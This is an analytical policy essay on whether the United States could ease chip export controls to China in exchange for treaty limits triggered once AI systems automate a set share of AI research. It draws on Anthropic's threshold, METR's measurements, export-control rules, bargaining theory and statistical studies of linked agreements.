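# Trading Chip Export Controls for Limits on Automated AI Research

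## What would be traded

Chip export controls require a government licence to sell advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022. These chips supply most of the processing power, or compute, that companies use to train and run AI systems. Some governments and analysts have discussed a chips-for-safety deal, in which Washington would ease the controls and Beijing would accept commitments on AI safety. Diplomats use the term linkage for negotiating two issues together so that a concession on one can be traded for a concession on the other.

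One version of the deal would leave ordinary AI development alone. Limits would begin only once AI systems were speeding up AI progress by doing a defined share of the work of AI researchers and engineers. This process is called AI research automation, and the level of automation at which agreed duties or limits begin is called a trigger. A tight trigger is set at a low level, so the limits begin early, while a loose trigger is set at a higher level and takes effect later.

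The bargain has two forms. In one, the trailing state (the closest rival of the country ahead in AI and compute, today China) accepts a tight trigger in return for chips. In the other, the leading state, today the United States, gives up some of its compute advantage in return for binding limits on both countries. A single treaty could contain both exchanges, but the two countries would give up different things. China would promise to stop early in a kind of research where it is behind, and might suspect that the rule would keep it behind. The United States would hand over hardware for its rival to keep, in return for a promise about conduct inside laboratories that it cannot easily observe.

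No government has published an offer that ties chip controls to a research automation trigger, so the evidence on whether either form could work is indirect. It comes from bargaining theory, statistics on other treaties, arms control, past trades of technology for restraint, and four years of US–Chinese dealings over chips.

### Why compute matters to automated research

AI researchers spend much of their time writing code, running experiments on clusters of chips, reading the results and deciding what to try next. If AI systems take over this work, better systems will do better research, which will produce still better systems. In some economic models, such automation could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

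Automated AI research needs chips both to run the AI workers and to carry out the experiments they devise. A laboratory with twice as many chips can run roughly twice as many copies of its best system, whereas a human team grows only as fast as it can hire.

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety framework of the American company that makes the Claude models, illustrates what doubling the rate of progress would mean. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples its compute and better algorithms triple what it gets out of each unit of compute. Together the two gains make a ninefold "effective scaleup". At double the rate of progress, the developer would make two such years' gains in one, an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9).

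To achieve an 81-fold combined gain from compute and algorithms in one year, a developer whose compute only triples must improve its algorithms 27-fold, which is three years of progress at the old pace of tripling each year. If its compute grows ninefold, its algorithms need only improve ninefold, or two years of progress. The numbers are only illustrative, but extra chips do partly substitute for research, so a country short of chips has to automate more of its research to keep the same pace.

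### The parts of a trigger

Negotiators who wanted a trigger would have to agree on what to measure, what level would activate the limits, who would judge whether it had been reached, and what limits would then apply. They have no treaty to copy, but AI companies have written similar thresholds for themselves. Anthropic's is the most instructive because the company declared in November 2026 that it had met the threshold.

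Anthropic counts its threshold as met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could fully substitute for its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. In the second, the company must "observe or expect" progress in aggregate AI capabilities at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, as opposed to more staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

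The condition about causes would be very important in a chips-for-safety deal. The chips that China received would speed up its progress, so they alone could set off a trigger that measured only pace.

The wording of a threshold matters as much as the number. Until April 2026, Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into a single year. Anthropic (2026) explains in its policy change log that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and the company specified the rate of progress. A productivity threshold would probably have been tighter, since doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. Two rival governments would have to reopen a treaty to fix the kind of ambiguity that Anthropic could fix with a minor revision.

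Anthropic has used both a tight and a loose wording for a threshold on automated AI research. The tight one, set in March 2025, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessments than it would like. The other wording, replacing the whole research staff, is far looser. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that Anthropic did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model in November 2026, was close to meeting it. An extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026), puts near-full automation at Anthropic plausibly at the end of 2027. By that rough estimate, the looser wording would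 give a frontier developer close to two more years before a limit applied.

How the limits affect a trailing state such as China depends heavily on whose automation triggers them. If each country's limits begin when its own developers reach a set level of automation, setting that level low would stop the United States first and give China time to catch up. If limits begin everywhere as soon as any developer reaches the level, setting it low would stop China while it is still behind. Company thresholds don't help in choosing between these rules, because each covers only one company.

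#### Who judges

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, and the events of late 2026 suggest how much discretion that involves. In an August risk report, the company put its acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated that the private figures implied 1.97, according to Zinner. METR called it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion based on its public findings, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had by then crossed it.

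Four days later, Anthropic declared in an amended stock-market filing that the threshold had been met. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It makes sense to allow expectations, because benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research behind it has been done, and Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But if a trigger depends on forecasts, each government has to trust the other side's forecasts, and Anthropic has not published the ones behind its declaration.

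The fullest outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying internal benchmark results, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's main estimate is a 1.9-fold speed-up, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers.

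*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. That 80% is a judgement by people with rare access to one company's internal data. Inspectors in a foreign laboratory would find it harder to separate the effect of automation from the effect of newly delivered chips.

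A trigger set at a factor of 2 would fall well inside METR's range, so two governments with the same data could honestly disagree about whether it had been reached. They would be unlikely to have the same data, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. An inspector from a rival state would need to see that evidence, but any company would have the strongest reason to withhold it from such an inspector. The problem is unlikely to ease with time. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

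#### What then applies

Anthropic does not have to stop anything when it crosses its threshold. It plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, pursue ambitious security research, systematically assess its models' alignment, and publish reports that outsiders review. It recommends more for the industry, including protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) against theft by top-tier states. It promises to promote those recommendations but does not commit to following them if other developers don't, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

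A government in the lead can make the same argument about its rival. For the United States, this is the main appeal of limits that bind both countries. Such limits would have to go beyond logging and reporting, perhaps by capping the compute developers use for automated research or pausing that research.

### How chip export controls work

The chips are easier to define than the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, keeps lists of goods with technical cut-offs. A company that wants to sell a listed product to certain destinations must apply for a licence, and the bureau decides under a published review policy. That policy may be a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal, or case-by-case review, which gives the applicant a real chance if it meets the conditions.

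Washington can therefore ease its controls in small steps by changing the review policy without changing the lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for example, opened case-by-case review to exports of some chips from the United States to China and Macau. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that sellers must first have independent laboratories in the United States test the chips, and that the presumption of denial still covers re-exports from other countries and transfers within China.

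The main measure of a chip in these rules is total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip can typically perform twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so multiplying by bit length puts its speeds at different bit lengths on one scale. Nvidia's H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8). At 16 bits it performs half as many operations, so its TPP is the same. Nvidia advertises speeds twice as high, but those count a shortcut for data full of zeros, which the official calculation leaves out. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368.

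| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review, January 2026 | | below 21,000 | below 6,500 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips that qualify, though the MI325X barely does. Nvidia's B200, which is one generation newer than the H200, does not qualify.

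The ceiling on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch stored data, limits a capability that TPP doesn't measure. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's TPP but 83% of its bandwidth. Training a model depends heavily on raw processing, but running a finished model often depends more on bandwidth, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights repeatedly as it generates output. Automated researchers are finished models working on long tasks, so a deal that graded chips by TPP alone would understate how much a chip like the H20 contributes to research automation.

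Chipmaking machines are a different kind of concession from chips. A shipment of chips adds a fixed amount of compute, which loses value as better chips appear. The machines would let China make its own advanced chips year after year, and would weaken any embargo the United States might later impose.

China can also get compute without importing chips, by using chips in another country's data centre over a network. The United States moved to restrict this remote access in November 2026 by requiring licences for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The supplier can switch off remote access, unlike chips it has already shipped, which makes remote access safer for Washington to offer but less valuable to Beijing.

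## Bargaining theory on linking two issues

Two countries will agree to a deal only if each prefers it to no deal. Since the late 1970s, economists and political scientists have worked out when linking two issues makes such a deal possible. They mostly had trade, war and the environment in mind, but their reasoning also applies to chip export controls and limits on AI research.

### Why a package can succeed where its parts fail

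A government will normally refuse a concession that leaves its country worse off, however much the other side would gain. But it may agree if the other side gives way on a second issue in return. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, took this argument from the economics of exchange, in which two traders who value goods differently can both gain from a swap. However, they attributed most of the publicised linkages of their day to countries trying to extend their power over one issue to others.

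In an invented example of a swap, scores measure how much better or worse off each outcome leaves a country than no deal. A tight trigger is worth −3 to the trailing state, which would have to stop research it wants to do, and +6 to the leading state, which would face a slower rival. Eased chip controls are worth +5 to the trailing state and −4 to the leading state. The trailing state would reject a deal on the trigger alone, and the leading state would reject a deal on chip controls alone. If they agree to both, the trailing state gains 2 (5 − 3) and so does the leading state (6 − 4).

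The package works because each country gets something that matters more to it than what it gives up. In *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, McKibben (2008) calls this an offsetting distributional pattern, in which the states attach importance to different issues.

A package can work even when both sides care equally about both issues. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) describes a model in which a president can propose policies, but a legislature and a foreign government can each veto them. Suppose there are two policies, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The foreign government wants both at 0, and the legislature wants both at 1. One policy is now at 0.75 and the other at 0.25. The president can't change either policy alone, because the legislature would veto any decrease and the foreign government would veto any increase. Yet both would accept a package that sets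 each policy at 0.5.

The package benefits both sides because a concession hurts less when a government already has most of what it wants on that issue. Musgrave measures dissatisfaction as the straight-line distance from a player's ideal point on a graph with one policy on each axis. The package cuts that distance from about 0.79 to 0.71 for both the legislature and the foreign government. If governments weigh chip controls and triggers this way, partly easing the controls in return for a partial limit on automated AI research should be easier to agree on than a complete swap.

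Governments have agreed to such packages. Putnam (1988) describes the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany agreed to extra fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, the United States committed to freeing domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan pledged new efforts to reach 7% growth. In Putnam's view, no earlier summit had so clearly left every government more satisfied. But these countries were allies, and none was giving a rival something the rival could later use against it.

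#### What happens without a deal

Every score in the example depends on what the two countries expect if they fail to agree. Musgrave assumes that the status quo continues. For states in a crisis, the alternative may be conflict, and Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, notes that linkage can sometimes create an agreement that both sides prefer to conflict. Neither case fits chips well, because without a deal both countries go on developing AI and Washington may change its controls anyway. Suppose Beijing expects to get four-fifths of the benefit without a deal, through looser American rules, smuggling or its own factories. The deal then adds only 1 for China, which is less than the 3 it would lose by accepting the trigger.

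Linkage can also rest on a threat. In *The Politics of Linkage*, Stein (1980) defines linkage as making a state's conduct on one issue depend on another state's behaviour on a different issue. He distinguishes coerced, threat-induced and mutual forms. In threat-induced linkage, one state threatens harm unless it gets its way. In mutual linkage, both states make their conduct conditional to escape an outcome that is worse for both than an available alternative.

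An American offer to ease existing chip controls looks like a promise in Washington but may look more like a ransom demand in Beijing, since the United States imposed the restrictions it is now offering to lift. A country that makes concessions to have restrictions lifted gives its rival a reason to impose new ones and demand more concessions. China might therefore refuse a package that would otherwise benefit it, to avoid inviting further demands.

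### How chips change the cost of a trigger

Sebenius (1983) shows in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding an issue can create or enlarge a "zone of possible agreement", the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal, but can also shrink or destroy it. He warns that unforeseen connections between the issues may upset the calculation.

The first version of the example added up the scores as if neither concession affected the other. But extra chips would speed up the trailing state's automated research, so it would reach the trigger sooner. The limits would then cut off research that the new chips had made possible, and the trailing state might lose 6 from the trigger instead of 3. The leading state would gain more from the trigger, say 8 instead of 6, because it would now restrain a faster rival. The trailing state would lose 1 from the package (5 − 6) and refuse it, although the leading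 state would gain 4 (8 − 4).

| Invented example | Trailing state | Leading state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight trigger alone | −3 | +6 | Trailing state refuses |
| Eased chip controls alone | +5 | −4 | Leading state refuses |
| Both, if chips do not affect the trigger | +2 | +2 | Both accept |
| Both, if chips bring the trigger closer | −1 | +4 | Trailing state refuses |
| The same, plus a third concession worth 2 | +1 | +2 | Both accept |

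The leading state can make the deal acceptable to the trailing state by conceding something on a third issue. If the trailing state gains 2 from that concession and the leading state loses 2, the trailing state ends up with +1 and the leading state with +2. Any concession would work if the trailing state gains more than 1 from it and the leading state loses less than 4.

More chips would be a poor choice for this extra compensation. Suppose the leading state adds chips worth another 2 to the trailing state, but they bring the trigger forward enough that the trailing state loses another 2. The trailing state is still at −1, and the leading state has given away more compute. The compensation has to be something that doesn't speed up AI research, such as a concession on tariffs. Or the two governments could loosen the trigger until the trailing state's loss from it is less than 5. The leading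 state could accept that as long as the looser trigger was still worth more than 4 to it.

This connection is strongest if the trigger measures only the pace of progress. Requiring automation to be a substantial cause of that pace, as Anthropic's threshold does, would weaken the connection but not remove it, because the trailing state would use some of the chips to run automated researchers.

Every further issue also makes the negotiation harder. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that Sebenius, as well as Tollison and Willett, emphasised the growth in transaction costs, the time and effort needed to reach a deal. A third issue would bring in more ministries and lobbies, and negotiators would have to judge how it affected the other two. The +1 that it leaves the trailing state in the example is small compared with that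 added time and effort.

### When the leading state has to be paid

All these scores assume that the trigger mainly holds back the trailing state. But if each country's limits depend only on its own developers, the leading state stops first.

Suppose a trigger of this kind is worth +2 to the trailing state and −2 to the leading state. The trailing state would now sign it without getting anything in return. Adding eased chip controls raises its gain to 7 and the leading state's loss to 6, so a chips-for-safety deal is the wrong package. For the leading state to accept the trigger, the trailing state would have to offer something it values at less than 2 and the leading state values at more than 2. It might, for example, restrain its own production of advanced chips or guarantee supplies of materials that the leading state needs.

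The leading state could still accept being stopped first if it feared that automated research was becoming dangerous. The −2 adds up the state's judgements of what it loses by pausing, what it gains from a rival that must also pause later, and how much safer the world would be. A government that took the danger seriously enough might reach a positive total. It might even give up chips as well if its rival would not sign otherwise. This is the only case in which the leading state would rationally trade its compute advantage for limits that bind it too.

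The two governments may also disagree about whose developers the limits would stop first. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that even people with rare access to a laboratory can differ on whether it has crossed a threshold. If each government believes that the limits would restrict its own developers more, each will ask the other for concessions. That disagreement alone could prevent them from agreeing on a trigger that both would have accepted with better information.

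Each side also has an incentive to choose the agenda that suits it. McKibben (2016), in *To Link or Not to Link?*, observes that states add and subtract issues to shift the outcome in their favour, and explains their choices by the effects of success and what they would lose by failing. A trailing state that would gain from the trigger alone has good reason to present AI safety as a shared duty for which nobody should demand concessions. If the trigger would hurt it, the same state would want chips on the agenda.

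### Chips now, restraint later

Even a package that leaves both countries better off can fail if one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Selling chips in return for a trigger creates this problem, because the trailing state receives the chips now but doesn't have to honor the trigger until later.

Nobody can recall chips once they have arrived. In the simplest version of the example, a trailing state that reaches the trigger can keep its promise and end up with +2, or break it and end up with +5. It will keep its promise only if it expects to lose more than 3 in some other way by breaking it. A leading state that foresees a breach expects to end up with −4, so it refuses to sell, and both countries miss a gain of 2. Reversing the order doesn't solve the problem, because if the trailing state had to stop its research before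 it received any chips, the leading state could then avoid a loss of 4 by keeping the chips.

#### When the payment changes the balance of power

Chips create a further difficulty because they affect what each side can demand in the next negotiation. Fearon's conference draft *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) studied this problem using territory. Two states bargain in a series of rounds. In each round, one proposes a division of the territory, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The odds of winning depend on how much territory each state held in the previous round, so a state that cedes territory in one round is less likely to win a war in the next.

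Fearon proves that a state in this position will not fight over the first small demand, provided that small transfers of territory change the odds of victory only slightly. Instead, it gives up a series of slices, each just small enough that losing it is no worse than a war. This is often called "salami tactics".

When territory affects power, a state concedes it in much smaller slices than it otherwise would. Let *c* be the cost of a war to the conceding state, and δ the weight it gives to the next round relative to this one. If each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the conceding state gives up *c*(1 − δ)² in every round. If the balance of power were fixed, it would give up *c*(1 − δ) at once and nothing afterwards. For example, if δ is 0.9 and a war costs as much as all the territory yields in one round, the state gives up 1% of the territory per round instead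 of 10% at once. By the same logic, Washington should part with advanced chips far more slowly than with goods of equal commercial value that do not strengthen China.

The outcome of repeated small concessions depends on how well a state can turn resources into power. With diminishing returns, the two sides tend to settle at a roughly even division. With increasing returns, the weaker side can gradually lose nearly everything. Compute could have closer to increasing returns once AI systems do much of the research, since better systems would help build still better ones. That would give the leading state a reason to resist even modest chip sales.

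Bargaining can break down when a small concession causes a sudden jump in power. Fearon's examples are strategic ground such as the Golan Heights and a river that shields a state only while the state holds all the land on its side. The state that wants the ground would promise not to exploit it. But both sides know that it would have a strong incentive to do so later, so its opponent may prefer to fight now. A shipment of chips that carried China past the point where automated research took off would have a similar effect, and chipmaking machines might too.

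Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of failure. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be what a rising state and a declining state could each secure by fighting, and let *B* be the total value of everything they have to divide, now and in future. Agreement fails when

δ*M*₁(next round) − *M*₁(now) > *B* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)].

The left side is the growth in the rising state's power. The right side is the surplus from a deal, which is what remains to share after each state gets as much as it could by fighting. If power shifts by more than the surplus, the rising state cannot credibly promise enough to make its opponent wait.

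Suppose two states are equally likely to win a war that would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over, but one of them is declining. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 40% of the original value (0.5 × 0.8). If it waits and its rival's chance of winning rises to 80%, the rival can demand 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and leave it with 36%, so a patient state fights now. If the rival's chance would rise only to 70%, waiting would leave the declining state with 44%, and it would keep the peace. In general, when war destroys a share *d* of the prize and both states are very patient, the declining state fights only if its rival's chance of winning will rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 25 percentage points here.

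Powell uses this result to qualify Fearon's. In Fearon's 1996 model, a jump of any size can cause a war if the states are patient enough. Powell shows that this happens only because the cost of war becomes trivial compared with an endless future. If war destroys a fixed share of the prize, only a large jump can cause a war, and he thinks jumps of that size are less plausible.

For chips, though, the low threshold may be more accurate. The leading state can prevent the shift in power by keeping its controls instead of starting a war, and it gives up little beyond chip sales and the gains from a deal. If refusing a deal destroyed just 2% of what was at stake, a shift of slightly more than 2 percentage points would be enough to prevent an agreement. The comparison is loose, since nobody can measure the stakes in AI this way, but it suggests that chip sales are easier to block than concessions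 made under threat of war.

#### Delivering in instalments

The standard remedy is to make the future matter more by splitting a bargain over time or linking issues. Tingley notes that theorists have suggested both because states that expect to keep dealing with each other tend to cooperate. In Fearon's and Powell's models, however, caring about the future makes a state less willing to concede, since it will face a stronger rival for longer. Caring about the future helps only if a state that cheats would lose something in later rounds.

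Instalments can provide that. If the leading state delivers the chips in five batches worth 1 each, it can stop after a breach. But the trailing state makes its concession when the trigger takes effect, and if all five batches have arrived by then, the leading state has nothing left to withhold. More than three batches would have to remain undelivered at that point. A "snapback" clause, which quickly restores lifted restrictions after a breach, has the same limit because it can stop future shipments but cannot bring back past ones.

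The trailing state could also make concessions in advance, such as accepting slower deliveries or placing the chips where inspectors could see them. These measures limit the shift in power, so the leading state would depend less on a promise about how its rival would use that power.

People in laboratory experiments keep promises somewhat better than these models predict. *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* reports experiments in which one player could offer another a payment to avoid a costly contest. Theory predicts that when offers are non-binding, proposers will offer no money and every pair will end up in conflict. Non-binding payments nevertheless reduced the waste from conflict, though less than binding ones did. Yet 30% of the players who received binding offers rejected them, which the theory also fails to predict. A government may likewise reject a package that leaves it only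 slightly better off than no deal.

### Selling chips or renting compute

Rented compute changes the incentives because the trailing state always has some future access left to lose. Suppose remote access is worth 1 per quarter to that state, and keeping to the trigger would reduce its payoff by 3. Breaking the agreement avoids that loss but forfeits all remaining access, so the state does better by keeping its promise if more than three quarters remain. Cheating would leave it worse off by 5 with eight quarters left, but better off by 1 with two left.

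In the example, five quarters of rent are worth as much to the trailing state as the sale, but with rent, unlike a sale, it matters when the trigger takes effect. The supplier still has enough to withhold if this happens in the first quarter of a five-quarter contract, but too little if it happens in the fourth. Since nobody knows when automation will reach the agreed level, a fixed contract could easily have too little time left by then. A rolling contract that always has at least four quarters to run would avoid this.

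The required period grows if the rented compute brings the trigger closer. At a cost of 6, the trailing state must stand to lose more than six quarters of access. Slow detection lengthens the period further, because a cheater keeps its access until inspectors discover the breach. If that takes two quarters, the contract must have more than five quarters left when the breach begins, or more than eight at a cost of 6.

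Renting also shifts risk from the supplier to the customer. The leading state could cut off access over an unrelated quarrel after the trailing state had already stopped its research. This risk makes the offer less appealing and also weakens the incentive to comply, which depends on the difference between the access the trailing state gets by complying and the access it gets by cheating. If the trailing state thinks each future quarter of access has only a 50% chance of arriving even if it complies, each quarter provides half the incentive of a guaranteed one, so it needs to have more than six quarters at stake.

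If the limits last only as long as the access, the trailing state can threaten to resume its research if the compute stops. In the example, the trigger is worth more to the leading state than what it loses by supplying the chips, so it would also lose if the deal collapsed. The threat is weaker if a pause does the trailing state lasting harm, for instance because its best researchers have moved elsewhere or the leading state has pulled further ahead.

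The supplier can restore access as easily as it can cut it off. Stein observes that a threat's credibility depends partly on whether the threatened action is reversible. A supplier might hesitate to end a whole agreement over an ambiguous benchmark result, but it could suspend part of the access while inspectors investigated. Partial suspension also helps against a form of salami tactics that Fearon's model suggests, in which a trailing state commits a series of breaches, each too small to justify cutting it off completely. The supplier can deter such breaches only if it has similarly small penalties.

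A sale, however, gives the trailing state something its rival cannot take away, so it may be the only offer that a distrustful government would accept. A deal could combine the two, with enough chips sold to persuade the trailing state to sign and enough compute rented to give it a reason to keep complying. In the example, the rented part would have to be worth more than 3 from the moment the trigger took effect.

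### When one dispute blocks another

Critics of linkage worry that it exposes cooperation on one issue to disputes over another. If the United States suspended chip deliveries in a trade dispute, China could suspend the research limits, even though neither government had any complaint about AI safety. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann 1997) models this risk as repeated dealings in which each side is tempted to cheat but both do better if neither cheats. When players link their punishments, a breach in one set of dealings can end cooperation in another. The model includes domestic as well as international dealings, so a broken bargain between a government and its legislature could have the same effect.

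Governments often act as if they shared this worry. In *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, Spagnolo (2001) writes that diplomats seem to favor keeping issues as separate as possible, and that states even have separate agreements on ozone-destroying chemicals and on whales. He argues that this is generally a mistake because linking issues, though it can spread a breakdown from one to another, also discourages cheating.

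In another invented case, a country would lose 5 if cooperation over chips ended and could gain only 2 by cheating, so the chip agreement has 3 to spare. The same country would lose 1 if a research limit collapsed but could gain 3 by cheating, so the limit would fail if it stood alone. If cheating on either agreement ends both, the country would lose 6 and gain at most 5, so it keeps both. Spagnolo calls the spare amount "slack enforcing power", and in Lohmann's work, punishments on one issue can similarly support cooperation on another.

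This reply is weaker when each form of cheating makes the other more valuable. A country that diverted chips to a secret project and hid automated research there would gain more than the two breaches would bring separately, because the chips would make the research more productive. If the two together were worth 7 instead of 5, the linked agreement would fail too. In Spagnolo's model, separate agreements usually do no better, because the country could still break both at once. They can do better if each country assigns the two issues to independent agencies that the other country trusts not to cheat at the same time. The United States and China would struggle to convince each other that their chip regulators and AI laboratories were that independent.

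Spagnolo also leaves out the bureaucratic and transaction costs of linkage, and Lohmann identifies conditions under which governments do better by keeping issues separate. Whether to link therefore depends on which measures the governments would agree to separately. In the main example, the trailing state refuses the trigger unless it receives chips, so linkage puts no existing limit at risk. But both governments might want some safety measures even without a chip deal, such as a channel for warning each other of serious accidents. Adding those measures to the package would gain nothing and would expose them to every dispute over chips.

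Even when linkage would benefit a country, its leader may not want it. President Richard Nixon obtained limits on Japanese textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since the Second World War. Musgrave found that Nixon resisted pressure to make a similar link between trade and security with Taiwan, although Taiwanese textiles posed a similar threat and the United States had similar leverage. He concludes that a leader's freedom of action may matter more for refusing a linkage than for forcing one. An American president who wanted to sell chips for commercial reasons, or to keep the controls for political ones, could leave the research trigger off the agenda even if a package would make both countries better off.

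## Statistical studies of linked agreements

Researchers need records of both failed and successful negotiations to measure how often a linked offer turns a refusal into an agreement. Failed talks leave no treaty for governments to archive, so few scholars had tested linkage statistically before the 2000s. Most of the evidence since then comes from alliances and trade talks.

### Trade offers in alliance negotiations

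*Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast, 2012) compared successful and failed negotiations over European military alliances from 1860 to 1945 to test whether talks were more likely to succeed when one side also offered trade cooperation. Poast took the successes from a database of alliance treaties and the failures from published diplomatic histories. Governments usually negotiate trade and alliances separately, so an offer that combines them is clearly a linkage.

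Poast used a method called matching, which pairs each negotiation that included a trade offer with a similar one that didn't, then compares how often the two groups reached agreement. In the doctoral dissertation *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, Poast estimated that an offer to add an economic dimension raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points.

That estimate is based on so few offers that one or two different outcomes could change it noticeably. The full dataset covers 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 127 (41%) ended without agreement. Only 12 of the 308 included a trade offer, and some of those came before 1860.

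Missing records probably inflate the estimate too. A successful offer appears in the treaty, but a failed one is known only if a diplomat wrote it down and a historian mentioned it. Suppose the histories record ten offers and eight led to agreement, a success rate of 80%. If another five offers failed and went unrecorded, the true rate is 53% (8 ÷ 15), which is lower than the 59% for all negotiations in the dataset. When Poast allowed for unrecorded offers, under some assumptions about the missing data, the largest possible effect fell from 36 points to 23.

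For 1815 to 1859, the same method gives the opposite result, with trade offers lowering the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. This sample is even smaller, so the size of the effect means little. But the reversal is plausible, because European governments began to value free-trade agreements only after Britain and France signed one in 1860. Before then, many people on the continent suspected that free trade was a British scheme to ruin their industries. In the late 1840s the British campaigner Richard Cobden explained that he and his allies had stopped urging free trade on foreigners because doing so only helped its opponents.

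China might likewise see American chips as a way to keep it dependent on American suppliers. Beijing would then value an offer of chips less than it would based on their performance alone, and the offer could give more influence to officials who want China to rely on its own chips.

Poast puts less weight on linkage in his later work. According to a roundtable review by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, he argues in a book that alliance talks succeed mainly when the parties agree on whom they would fight and how. If their war plans are incompatible, the talks are likely to fail, especially if the countries have attractive alternatives. By analogy, Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on what is dangerous about automated AI research, and China's own chip industry would count as an alternative.

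### Package deals in farm trade

Linkage can also work by changing who lobbies a government. Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, studied American attempts to open Japanese and European farm markets between 1970 and 1999. Farmers in both places fought hard against imports, while industrial exporters had little reason to care about beef or rice. If a government could win better terms for industrial exports only by conceding on agriculture, those exporters had a reason to lobby against the farmers.

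Davis examined 267 cases, each a farm product under negotiation, and graded the linkage in each on a scale from 0 to 3. Talks about agriculture alone scored 0, and loosely connected talks on several sectors scored 1. The top score went mainly to the Uruguay Round of world trade talks (1986–1994), in which governments had to accept or reject a single package. Davis then used a statistical model to estimate the chances of no, minor or major liberalisation, controlling for factors such as economic growth and budget pressure.

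| Change in the negotiation | Effect on the chance of major liberalisation, Japan | Effect, European Union |
|---|---|---|
| From no linkage to the strongest linkage | +70 points | +41 points |
| From no threat to the strongest threat | +38 points | No significant effect |
| Ruling that the policy broke trade rules | +66 points | No significant effect |

Japan's decisions on rice and fish illustrate the difference between strong and weak linkage. In December 1991 the head of the world trade body proposed concluding all sectors of the Uruguay Round together. Japan's export association endorsed the plan at once and urged the government to be more flexible on agriculture. Two years later Japan ended its ban on rice imports. At a regional trade meeting in 1998, where the sectors were only loosely connected, business stayed largely silent and Japan refused even a small concession on fish.

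*International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004) supports the statistics with further case studies of how linkage mobilised interest groups. The main weakness is that the scores depend on where the talks took place. Every farm product in the Uruguay Round gets the highest score, so the estimate may include the effects of anything else that set that round apart. The 267 cases are also far from independent, because governments settled many of them in the same package.

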